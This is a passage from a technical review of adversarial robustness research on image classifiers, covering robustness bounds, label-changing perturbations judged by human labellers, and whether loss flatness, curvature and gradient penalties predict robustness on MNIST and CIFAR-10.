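Earlier versions of this theory covered only the number of errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, October 2025) extended it to cross-entropy and many other losses. The error count already gives a weak lower bound on cross-entropy, because −ln p is never less than 1 − p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct digit. If ten equally common digits can all become the same grey image, the lowest possible error is 0.9, while the lowest possible cross-entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. The paper's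 numerical experiments produced tighter bounds for cross-entropy than the error count provides.

Bounds of this kind can distinguish an impossible task from a failure of training. A network that gives every digit the same probability has a loss of 2.30 at every budget. At a budget of 0.5, almost no improvement on that loss is possible, so further training won't help. If the bound at 0.4 is much lower, as the accuracies above imply, a network stuck at 2.30 there has failed to find a better solution.

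The theory also gives a formula for an optimal classifier on the sample. For cross-entropy with a hard budget, each training image receives a score, and each digit takes the highest score among its images within ε of the input. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. Because the classifier works by comparing inputs with the sample images, the theory does not determine an answer for inputs further than ε from all of them, and accuracy on new digits could be much lower than on the sample. The limit on robust accuracy computed from a small sample is also usually too high, since a classifier can adapt to those particular images and a larger sample would contain more pairs of different digits that can be perturbed into the same image.

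For l∞ attacks on MNIST, the upper limit on robust accuracy is probably uninformative at budgets below 0.5. With a budget of 0.3 per image, an attacker can make two images identical only if no pixel differs by more than 0.6. Different digits, and even most pairs of the same digit, have at least one pixel that is white in one image and black in the other. The best possible accuracy on a sample should therefore stay close to 100% until shortly before 0.5, far above what any trained network achieves at 0.4. For l2 attacks, the limit falls over a wider range of budgets. A 4 and a 9 that differ by 16 fully flipped pixels are a distance of 4 apart, so a budget of 2 per image is enough to make them identical. Other pairs need larger budgets, and at a large enough budget the attacker can erase the digits altogether.

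## When a permitted perturbation changes the digit itself

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the label of the original image, however the attacker has changed the pixels. This is harmless at a small budget, because nobody would read the altered image differently. With a large budget, the attacker can add or erase enough of a stroke to turn a 3 into a 5. Robust accuracy then counts the answer 3 as correct and the answer 5 as wrong, even though the image now shows a 5.

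Under an l2 budget, the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a 3 that became a 5 when 20 pixels changed. A change to 20 pixels has an l2 length of at most √20, or about 4.5.

An l∞ attacker cannot turn a black pixel white at the usual budgets but can change the contrast of whole strokes. A new stroke on a black background can have a brightness of at most ε. To hide an existing stroke, the attacker dims it to 1 − ε and brightens the pixels around it to ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε.

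| l∞ budget | Contrast of a new stroke | Remaining contrast of an old stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Once the budget exceeds one third, strokes added by the perturbation become easier to see than the original strokes it tries to hide. This threshold is only a rough guide, since people also use shape and context to recognize digits, but it suggests that budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 may permit quite different changes.

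Thresholds make a network insensitive to such changes. The filter ReLU(x − 0.3) outputs zero for a stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.3, even if a person sees it clearly. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding can make a 1 identical to an altered version that people read as a 4, so the classifier must give both the same answer. The group calls the altered image an invariance-based adversarial example because the classifier's answer stays the same even though the digit people see has changed.

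### Making the images and asking people

Jacobsen and colleagues' attack doesn't depend on the classifier being tested, so the same images can be used to test every classifier. It compares a test image, say an 8, with every training image of a different digit, after rotating the training images by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels, slanting them by up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%. The closest match becomes the target.

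One version of the attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. It finds the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, groups them into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. A generative network then scores how plausible each result is as a digit. This selection halved the number of changed pixels, and successful images had about 26 changed pixels on average. The simpler l∞ version picks a target digit that tends to give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moves each pixel towards the target by at most 0.3.

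Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images. The reported success rates were 55% for the version that changes few pixels and 21% for the l∞ version. These rates seem to count every image whose most common label changed. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for only 48 of the 100 images from the first version and 14 of the 100 from the second.

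The researchers then tested networks on the images whose digit had changed. Six classifiers, including an undefended one, still gave the original digit for almost every l∞ image. The l2-trained network got one image right. Because the undefended network did no better than the others, this test could not show that robust training had made the networks worse. On the images with few changed pixels, the undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time, the l∞-trained network 56% and the l2-trained network 27%. The 2019 evidence against l∞ training in particular was therefore weak.

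### The 2020 follow-up

A year later, largely the same group added a budget of 0.4 and images made by hand. One researcher altered 50 test images in a pixel editor that enforced the budget, trying to change the digit. The table gives the percentage of images for which people switched to a new digit.

| Method | l∞ 0.3 | l∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 21 | 37 |
| By hand | 26 | 88 |

The automated attack missed most of what was possible at a budget of 0.4. The jump from 26% to 88% fits the contrast calculation, in which new strokes become higher in contrast than old ones between the two budgets.

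The next table shows how often five classifiers agreed with people on the automatically generated images whose digit had changed. ABS stands for analysis by synthesis, which classifies an image by trying to reproduce it.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | l∞ 0.3 | l∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| l∞-trained at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| l2-trained at 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
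| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network now scores clearly higher, but the l∞ columns are based on only about 21 and 37 images. The undefended network was also a ResNet-18, a different architecture from the l∞-trained network, and it scored far higher than the undefended network of 2019. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the choice of undefended network.

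For a cleaner comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained a single architecture, Mądry's, at l∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained at less than 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. The lower agreement persists beyond the training budget, even though robustness largely disappears just past it. For example, a network trained at 0.2 was more likely than an undefended one to miss a changed digit when the perturbation was 0.3 or larger.

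Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found an effect in the same direction with this architecture. On 100 hand-made images from the 2020 study, accuracy by human labels fell from 80.0% to 57.9% after l∞ training at 0.3. They then trained a network on both PGD images and 500 label-changing images, using labels from ten people. Compared with PGD training alone, accuracy under PGD fell from 88.9% to 79.0%, while accuracy on the hand-made images rose from 57.9% to 71.0%. An ordinary network retrained on label-changing images alone had a clean accuracy of 95.0% when those images carried human labels, but 7.9% when they carried the algorithm's labels, which were those of the starting images.

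### A correct proof about the wrong label

A network that withstands every change within 0.3 of an image gives the same answer for every permitted version, including any that people read as another digit. The only open question for such a network is how often that happens.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a certified network by Zhang and colleagues, which has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test set at an l∞ budget of 0.4. On all 100 automated images at that budget, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63%. On the 50 hand-made images, its answers matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is often wrong for images perturbed by 0.4.

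A network can ignore changes that matter to people and still classify new test digits well. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small model. One feature, equal to +1/2 or −1/2, determines the true class. Another, equal to +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the class in general but nearly always matches it in the dataset, because whoever collected the data removed the unusual cases. A classifier that relies on the second feature keeps its prediction under any l∞ change up to 0.99, although a change just above 0.5 can flip the true class. Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem because the test images went through the same cleaning.

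MNIST digits are centred and scaled to a standard size, so simple features can help identify them. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5, for instance, is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains useful under l∞ changes of 0.4. To weaken such clues, the researchers rotated and shifted the training digits before attacking them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

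### How far apart are different digits?

The smallest distance between images of different digits can help estimate a safe budget, but it depends on the images compared and can only fall as more are added. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in l∞, and that no test image is closer than 0.812 to a training image of another digit. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, used 10,000 images and found minimums of 0.88 in l∞, 3.03 in l2 and 19.16 in l1. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s, and still found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in l2. The table gives the smallest figure for each norm and half that figure, which is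 the budget at which the closest pair can be perturbed into the same image.

| Norm | Smallest distance | Half of it | Common budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 |
| l2 | 2.83 | 1.42 | 2 |
| l1 | 19.16 | 9.58 | 10 |

At the common l2 and l1 budgets, the closest pairs of images of different digits can be perturbed into the same image, but at the l∞ budget they cannot. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are separated like this, a perfectly robust classifier exists. At a budget of 0.3, an attacked image is at most 0.3 from its original and therefore at least 0.437 from every image of another digit, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right on these data. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) shows how to build a two-layer network that does this with 100% certified accuracy. Both proofs, however, rely on the assumption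 that every image within the budget keeps its original label.

Risse and colleagues interpret the distance between classes as the change needed to alter the correct answer, and conclude that it is reasonable to require robustness at 0.3 on MNIST. The hand-made images contradict that interpretation, because people changed their answer for 88% of them at 0.4, just over half the smallest distance in the table.

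The l∞ distance is misleading here because a single pixel that is white in one image and black in the other puts it close to 1, even if the two digits look alike. Ding and colleagues therefore measured the separation between classes in l2, although they were studying l∞ robustness. The dataset also contains only a tiny fraction of the images that people can read. A person can recognize a 5 even if it is fainter or more crooked than the ones in the dataset. In Goodfellow's comparison, images of different digits differed in at least 63 pixels, more than three times as many as it took to turn the 3 into a 5.

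### Can any norm ball match human judgement?

A "norm ball" is the set of all images within a given budget of an original. To match human judgement, it would have to contain every image that people label the same as the original and exclude all others. Goodfellow shows that l2 does this badly. Uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 easy to read but moves it by 4.8 in l2, much further than the 2.83 between the 4 and the 9. An l2 budget large enough to include the noisy 4 therefore also includes the 9.

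The l∞ norm orders the perturbations correctly in that example, but not in others. Shifting a digit by one pixel usually changes some pixel's value by nearly 1 and leaves the digit the same, while a perturbation of l∞ size 0.4 can turn it into a different digit. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports a similar problem for CIFAR-10, where scaled, rotated and shifted test images all fell outside the paper's norm budgets, although people would give them the same labels.

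In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recruited 399 people to test whether images that are close in a norm can look different. Separate groups saw original images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images altered to mislead people as well as networks. Changing about 4% of the pixels in a digit (roughly 31) reduced people's accuracy to 3%.

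Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance, which always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, anyone could classify every image by comparing it with one example of each digit. The proof does not rule out imperfect distances that work better than l2 or l∞. Even with one of those, a single budget for all digits would be awkward, because Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

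Defenders of norm budgets mostly concede these points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, and *RobustBench* (2020) calls robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". Goodfellow describes the norm ball as a toy game that lets researchers label new images without asking people. He thinks the budget should be as large as possible without changing the class.

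This reply seems right about testing. If a change is too small for anyone to read the digit differently, a network that changes its answer has made a mistake, regardless of the choice of norm. The reply is less reassuring about training, since even training at small budgets made networks more likely to overlook real changes to the digit.

Whether a perturbation is small enough to preserve the label also depends on the data and on the network under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to label CIFAR-10 images attacked at the usual budget of 8/255. They estimated that roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their labels, which would limit human accuracy to about 90%. The study was small, and its attacks targeted a highly robust network. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large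 Perturbation Bounds* (2022) offers a reason why the network's robustness matters. In a simple model, attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit incidental features, while attacks on a robust one have to alter the features that define the class.

### Reading accuracies at 0.3 and 0.4

The hand-made images allow a rough estimate of the robust accuracy of a classifier that always agreed with people. At 0.3, it would change its answer for at least 26% of the images, so its robust accuracy could be no higher than about 74%. Mądry's first public network still had 88.00% after years of attacks. If its true robust accuracy is close to that, then for at least 14% of the test images the network must keep giving the original digit after a change that stops people from seeing it. With only 50 hand-made images, this estimate could easily be off by ten points or more, but accuracies near 90% at 0.3 probably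 include a noticeable share of answers that people would call wrong.

At 0.4, the same calculation limits a classifier that agrees with people to about 12% robust accuracy. The certified network scores 87%, so for around three quarters of the images it must give a wrong answer to some perturbation within the budget. The networks that kept 85% to 87% accuracy under PGD at 0.4 very likely have the same fault, and raising that accuracy further would make them worse at recognising digits. The problem appears well below 0.5, the budget at which every digit can become the same grey image.

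Low accuracies are easier to interpret. An undefended network that scores 0% at a limit of 0.3 is failing on many images that people still read correctly, since even deliberate redrawing changed the digit in only about a quarter of cases. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) argues that a limit of 0.1 prevents a change of class in nearly black-and-white images, so changed digits should have little effect on either high or low accuracies at that limit.

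## Does a flat loss around the image predict robustness?

Attacks take time to run, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust. If the shape of the loss surface around an image predicted how much the image can be changed before the network misclassifies it, an evaluator could measure that shape instead. Among Sinha and colleagues' five networks, the one with the most stable loss surface was also the most robust. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, but a short calculation shows why there might be one.

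### A bound from slope and curvature

Follow the loss along the straight line from an image x to x + δ. It starts out rising at the rate g·δ, where g is the gradient at x, and the rate changes on the way if the surface curves. If the upward curvature is at most K everywhere within the budget, adding up the rises along the line gives

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖* + Kε²/2

Here ‖g‖* is the dual norm of the gradient (l2 for an l2 budget, l1 for an l∞ budget), and the curvature K is measured per unit of distance in the budget's norm.

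The network reads an image correctly as long as the loss stays below ln 2. Suppose the loss at an image can rise by 0.64 before it gets there. Setting the last two terms equal to 0.64 and solving for ε gives the l2 distance within which no attack can succeed:

| Largest curvature K | Safe distance, slope 0.5 | Safe distance, slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
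| 8 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

At a curvature of 8, removing the slope entirely adds only 0.06 to the safe distance. The bound is also valid only if K holds over the whole permitted region. The curvature at the image isn't enough, because a surface can be flat there and bend sharply a little further out.

The bound weakens quickly as the budget grows. Making the budget ten times larger multiplies the slope term by 10 and the curvature term by 100, and K can only stay the same or increase as the region expands. In l∞ the bound soon becomes too weak to be useful. If the curvature is 0.1 per unit of l2 distance in every direction, the curvature term is at most 0.035 at an l∞ budget of 0.03. At a budget of 0.3, where a change can have an l2 length of 8.4, the term can reach 3.5, about five times ln 2.

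*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) derives the same safe distance by treating the loss as exactly quadratic around the image. It also derives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, which equals the safe distance when the gradient points in the direction of strongest curvature. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the average cosine between these two directions was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after some training on attacked images, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Because real losses are not quadratic, these formulas describe a tendency and don't provide guarantees for an actual network.

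With ReLU units, each logit is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero between the kinks and undefined on them. Curvature measured at a single point can therefore be useless, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much the gradient changes over a short but finite distance. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead uses smooth units and bounds the curvature over the entire input space to certify safe distances. If no layer increases l2 distances, the network's curvature is at most the sum of the bounds for its layers.

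### Penalising the slope on MNIST

The bound suggests that networks could be trained without attacks by adding the size of the input gradient to the loss. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun did this in the early 1990s to improve ordinary accuracy. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) revived the method as a defence and tested it on MNIST and other datasets. Their networks resisted FGSM images made for other networks well, but seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.

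In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) replaced the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in the penalty with the gradient of the true digit's lead, which is its logit minus the largest other logit. On MNIST, the resulting network's average gradient norm was about a tenth of an ordinary network's. Its average Hessian norm, which measures curvature using the matrix of second derivatives, was about a third of the ordinary network's. The table gives percentage accuracy under 10-step iterated FGSM.

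| Training on MNIST | Clean | l∞ 0.1 | l∞ 0.2 | l∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 99.1 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 99.1 | 62.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the loss | 99.2 | 87.9 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the lead | 98.4 | 88.1 | 64.9 | 26.7 |

The two penalties work equally well at a budget of 0.1 but differ at larger budgets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the softmax and cross-entropy, which already make the gradient of the loss very small. They also concede that any gradient penalty loses its effect as the budget grows, because it relies on an approximation that holds only near the image. The adversarial training in the table was a poor example of the method. Mądry's PGD-trained network kept close to 90% accuracy at 0.3, compared with 26.7% for the best penalty here, and the 26.7% may be too high because the attack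 used only 10 steps.

Yu and colleagues also measured Mądry's two MNIST networks on 100 test images. The l1 norm of the gradient of the lead averaged about 500 for the ordinary network and 50 for the robust one, and the Hessian norms were 1.26 and 0.53. If both networks had the same leads and flat enough surfaces, a tenfold smaller gradient would mean a tenfold larger l∞ margin. Croce and Hein found average l∞ distances of 0.066 and 0.326 for two networks from the same group, a fivefold difference. The gradient norm ranks the ordinary and robust networks correctly but overstates the difference between their margins, which is unsurprising because it ignores the size of the lead.

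A penalty can also cover the whole budget. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines flatness as the largest l1 norm of the gradient anywhere within the l∞ budget ε. If that maximum is G, the loss cannot rise by more than εG. This bound needs no curvature term because G already accounts for any steepening within the budget. During training, the method uses PGD to search for the steepest point around each image and penalises the gradient there. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the network had 96.82% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 95.37% after adversarial training and 2.04% after ordinary training.

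The flat network's advantage over adversarial training is 1.45 points, less than the 2.8 points that Mądry's network lost when its attackers added 19 restarts. All the attacks on the flat network used gradients, so thresholds could have hidden some of its weaknesses. Xu and colleagues argue that l∞ robustness implies robustness in every other norm, because an l2 ball of radius 0.3 lies inside an l∞ ball of radius 0.3. Their argument is correct but has little practical value on MNIST, where the usual l2 budget is 2.

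### Curvature and linearity on photographs

Most of the work on curvature used colour photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that training on attacked images greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around CIFAR-10 images. To test whether the lower curvature caused the robustness, they trained networks without attacked images and penalised the change in the loss gradient between each image and a point a short step away in the direction of the gradient's sign.

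Reducing the curvature of the loss raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3% for one architecture and to 41.4% for a wider one. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%. A gradient-free attack on the wider network did no better than PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing networks, because the researchers changed the curvature and robustness increased. Since adversarial training still did better, low curvature near the image may account for most of its benefit, but apparently not all.

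Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoided second derivatives. For each permitted change δ, they compared the actual loss with the prediction of the linear approximation, L(x) + g·δ, and took the largest error over the whole budget. The loss can rise by no more than the slope term plus this error. They measured it during training for CIFAR-10 networks that had trained against PGD with different numbers of steps:

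| PGD steps in training | Largest linearity error | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The linearity error is roughly a hundred times larger in the fragile networks than in the robust ones, although their clean accuracies are similar. Qin and colleagues then used it as a penalty. With two search steps per image, penalising the linearity error alone gave 44.50% accuracy, while adversarial training gave 0.0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, penalising both the error and the slope gave 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took a fifth of the time. At 16/255, every method they tried stayed below 8%.

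A penalty on curvature can work without a penalty on slope because the loss cannot fall below zero. Where the loss is already low, it can slope steeply only if it also curves, since otherwise a small step downhill would make it negative. If the curvature is at most K, the square of the slope is at most 2K times the loss. For instance, at a loss of 0.01 and a curvature of at most 2, the slope cannot exceed 0.2. Qin and colleagues prove a related result for cross-entropy.

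Xu and colleagues concluded instead that flatness matters more than linearity, after plotting the loss around two MNIST images and finding it flat but not linear. But a flat enough surface is also close to linear, because if the gradient never exceeds G within the budget, the linearity error cannot exceed 2εG. Two plots and an accuracy difference of about one percentage point are not enough evidence to show which penalty is better.

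A more recent method moves the quadratic bound from the pixels to the logits. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use the fact that cross-entropy has a curvature of at most 1/2 with respect to the logits, whatever the network. If an attack changes the list of logits by Δ, then

L(attacked) ≤ L(clean) + q·Δ + ‖Δ‖₂²/4

where q lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, p_k for each wrong class and p_k − 1 for the right one. With two classes and a probability of 0.9 for the right one, suppose an attack lowers the right logit by 1 and raises the other by 1. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.60, and the bound is 0.81. The curvature condition holds everywhere without any effort, but someone still has to find the perturbation that moves the logits most.

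You and Lee minimised this bound in place of the usual loss on attacked images, but tested it only on photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.33% to 49.91% for PGD training and from 37.22% to 41.53% for one single-step method. The largest curvature around each image, averaged over 1,000 images, generally fell. The one clear failure was FGSM training with a random start, where accuracy dropped from 43.34% to 38.48%. For two other single-step methods, accuracy rose by 0.7 and 0.9 points under 20-step PGD but by almost nothing under AutoAttack, so some of the smoother surfaces may simply have made it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples.

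### Shifts inside 48 digit networks

Ismalej and colleagues compared a larger set of MNIST networks, using the geometry of the last hidden layer instead of the loss. They trained 48 small networks on only 1,000 images each, so clean accuracy was around 90%, and ran single-step attacks on 1,000 test images. They compressed the layer's 64 values to three coordinates and mainly measured how far an attack shifts an image in this space, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. They also checked whether the original was still among the ten clean images nearest to its attacked version.

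Ismalej and colleagues compared rankings and did not calculate correlations. When each network was tested against the attack it was trained on, the l∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. At the three larger budgets, however, these networks had the largest shifts, averaged over all the attacks, of the three kinds of adversarially trained network. The researchers conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank defences in opposite ways.

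The disagreement depends on comparing different attacks. At the largest budget, their l∞ attack, which leaves most of its budget unused, moved images by an average l2 distance of only 0.64, compared with 2.63 for FGSM. When all the networks face the same FGSM attack, the two measures agree, as the figures for the largest budget show:

| Training | Accuracy lost, own attack | Accuracy lost, FGSM | Mean shift under FGSM |
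|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 32.6 points | 0.0061 |
| l2 | 39.8 points | 41.2 points | 0.0075 |
| l∞ | 17.3 points | 72.1 points | 0.0095 |
| Clean images only | – | 85.6 points | 0.0125 |

The four kinds of network ranked in the same order by accuracy under FGSM and by mean shift at four of the five budgets, and at the smallest budget the l2- and l∞-trained networks were practically tied. However, compared with ordinary training, l∞ training removed about a quarter of the shift but only a sixth of the accuracy loss. The study therefore gives some support to using geometry as a diagnostic, as long as every network faces the same attack. Measuring the shift still requires choosing and running an attack.

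### Multiplying the logits

So far, networks with smoother loss surfaces have mostly been more robust. But the slope of the loss at the image is not a reliable predictor of robustness on its own. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive number s can change the loss surface greatly, yet the largest logit stays the largest at every point in pixel space, so the predictions, the margins in pixel space and the true robust accuracy do not change.

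For a linear classifier that chooses between two digits, let m be the true digit's lead and w the gradient of that lead. After scaling,

- the loss is ln(1 + exp(−sm));
- its gradient has length s‖w‖₂ / (1 + exp(sm)).

The factor s increases the gradient, but for a correctly classified image the exponential eventually outweighs it. In an earlier example, the lead was 1.4 and its gradient was (6, −3, 2), with length 7, so the l2 margin was 1.4/7 = 0.2. The table shows the effect of scaling on that image. Its last column uses the l2 version of Xu and colleagues' bound to give the largest distance R at which the loss at the image, plus R times the steepest slope within R, stays below ln 2.

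| Scale s | Loss | Slope at the image | Curvature at the image | True margin | Safe distance from the steepest slope nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.38 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.80 | 10.6 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.032 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.0000008 | 0.00006 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

Between s = 1 and s = 10, the slope at the image shrinks by a factor of more than 20,000, and the curvature there by almost 2,000. Either number would make the last classifier look far more robust than the second, although the two give the same answer to every possible image. The distance calculated from the steepest slope nearby hardly changes. At s = 10 the surface is almost level around the image but becomes steep near the boundary, where the slope is 35, and a search over the whole region includes this steep part.

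Defensive distillation does nearly this to real networks. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the distilled network was trained with its logits divided by 50 and then run without the division. This corresponds to s = 50, which would reduce the slope in the example above to about 10⁻²⁸. Their distilled MNIST networks had gradients so small that FGSM usually left the image unchanged. Perturbations computed on another network still fooled them easily, as did a version of FGSM that lowered the loss for a chosen wrong digit, because that loss is large and its gradient does not vanish.

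Training can therefore reduce a penalty on the gradient of the loss at correctly classified images by enlarging the logits, without moving any decision boundary. This doesn't necessarily happen. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalised networks kept small but non-zero probabilities for the other digits, while distilled networks did not. Smaller logits reduce a penalty on the gradient of the lead, but they also raise the ordinary loss, which works against shrinking them. Yu and colleagues' tenfold reduction in gradient norm could still come partly from smaller logits.

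### A staircase in front of the network

Measuring slopes at many points around the image doesn't solve the problem either. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, criticised CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates the steepest slope near an image by sampling the gradient at random points around it. His counterexample takes an ordinary, fragile network and first rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255, so the network's output is constant between multiples and jumps at them.

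MNIST pixels are already multiples of 1/255, so the staircase doesn't change clean digits or adversarial examples saved as ordinary image files, and the network is as fragile as before. But the slope and curvature are zero at practically every point a random sample could hit, so CLEVER would rate the network as extremely robust.

A loss with jumps does not disprove the bound, because the bound assumes a loss without them. Goodfellow shows that this assumption helps little in practice. Replacing each jump with a short ramp makes the surface continuous, as the bound requires, but a sample still misses the ramps if they are narrow enough. A ramp that takes up a thousandth of a step is a thousand times as steep as the original surface, so the true maximum slope is very large even though nearly all of the surface is level. The evaluator cannot tell from the score that the sample missed the ramps.

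The reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), points out that CLEVER uses gradients of the logits, which the softmax does not flatten, and that sampling around the image often escapes a small masked region. Both points are fair, and the first deals with the scaling example. The reply accepts that rounded inputs need separate treatment. Such inputs are realistic on MNIST, because rounding every pixel to black or white is a popular defence and adversarial training produces similar thresholds by itself.

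### Pictures of the surface

Many papers support their claims with a three-dimensional plot of the loss around an image. To make one, the researcher picks two directions α and β in pixel space and computes L(x + iα + jβ) for a grid of values i and j. Yu and colleagues did this for two CIFAR-10 networks with 0.0% and 44.71% accuracy under attack. The loss around the image formed a narrow, steep-sided valley for the fragile network and a wide basin for the robust one. Plots of the loss over the weights looked much the same for both.

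Such a plot shows 2 directions out of 784. A random direction typically has a component of only 1/28 along the gradient. If the gradient has length 7, moving a distance of 1 along it raises the linear part of the loss by 7, while moving as far in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.25. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few directions curve strongly, so a plot along random directions will probably miss them too. In Yu and colleagues' plots, an undefended network looks safe along random directions, but wrong answers appear very close to the image when one axis follows an attack.

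Plotting the loss along an attack's direction helps only if the attack is effective. On Mądry's network, the gradient-free attack succeeded in l2 along a direction perpendicular to the one PGD had searched, so a plot along PGD's direction would have shown a flat loss and made the network look robust. You and Lee plotted the loss along the gradient direction and a random direction for a single image, and sensibly measured curvature for 1,000 others.

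Cross-entropy also flattens the loss surface wherever the true digit has a large lead. If the true digit's logit exceeds those of nine equal rivals by 2, the loss is 0.80; at a lead of 5 it is 0.06, and at 8 it is 0.003. A plot of the loss looks equally flat at leads of 5 and 8, although the second image may be much further from the boundary. Yu and colleagues therefore plot the lead itself, so the boundary appears as the line where the lead is zero. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant stretches this plot vertically but leaves the boundary in place.

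### Slope relative to the lead

Dividing the lead by its slope removes the effect of scaling altogether. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove that no change shorter than R can replace the true digit with a given rival as long as R is at most

(lead over that rival) / (largest dual norm of the lead's gradient within R)

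Multiplying the logits by s multiplies both the lead and its slope by s, so their ratio stays the same. For a linear classifier, this ratio is the exact margin, 0.2 in the example. If the surface is curved and the slope of the lead is 7 at the image but reaches 10 within a distance of 0.15, the formula would still give 0.2 using the slope at the image alone, but the guaranteed margin is only 1.4/10 = 0.14.

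Two kinds of flatness therefore imply robustness. In the first, the loss is low at the image and its slope is small everywhere within the budget. In the second, the slope of the lead stays small relative to the lead over the same region. The gradient or curvature of the loss at the image does not imply robustness by itself, though it may be useful for comparing networks with similar logits and smooth surfaces. The lead divided by its slope at the image is a better estimate because scaling does not affect it, but it becomes infinite if the surface is a staircase and the image lies on a flat step.

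The reliable quantities are also the hard ones to measure. Finding the steepest point near an image is a search problem much like finding an adversarial example. A gradient-based search can miss a narrow steep region, for the same reason that PGD can, and so overestimate robustness. A guarantee needs a proven upper limit on the slope, and Hein and Andriushchenko could calculate a useful one only for networks with a single hidden layer.

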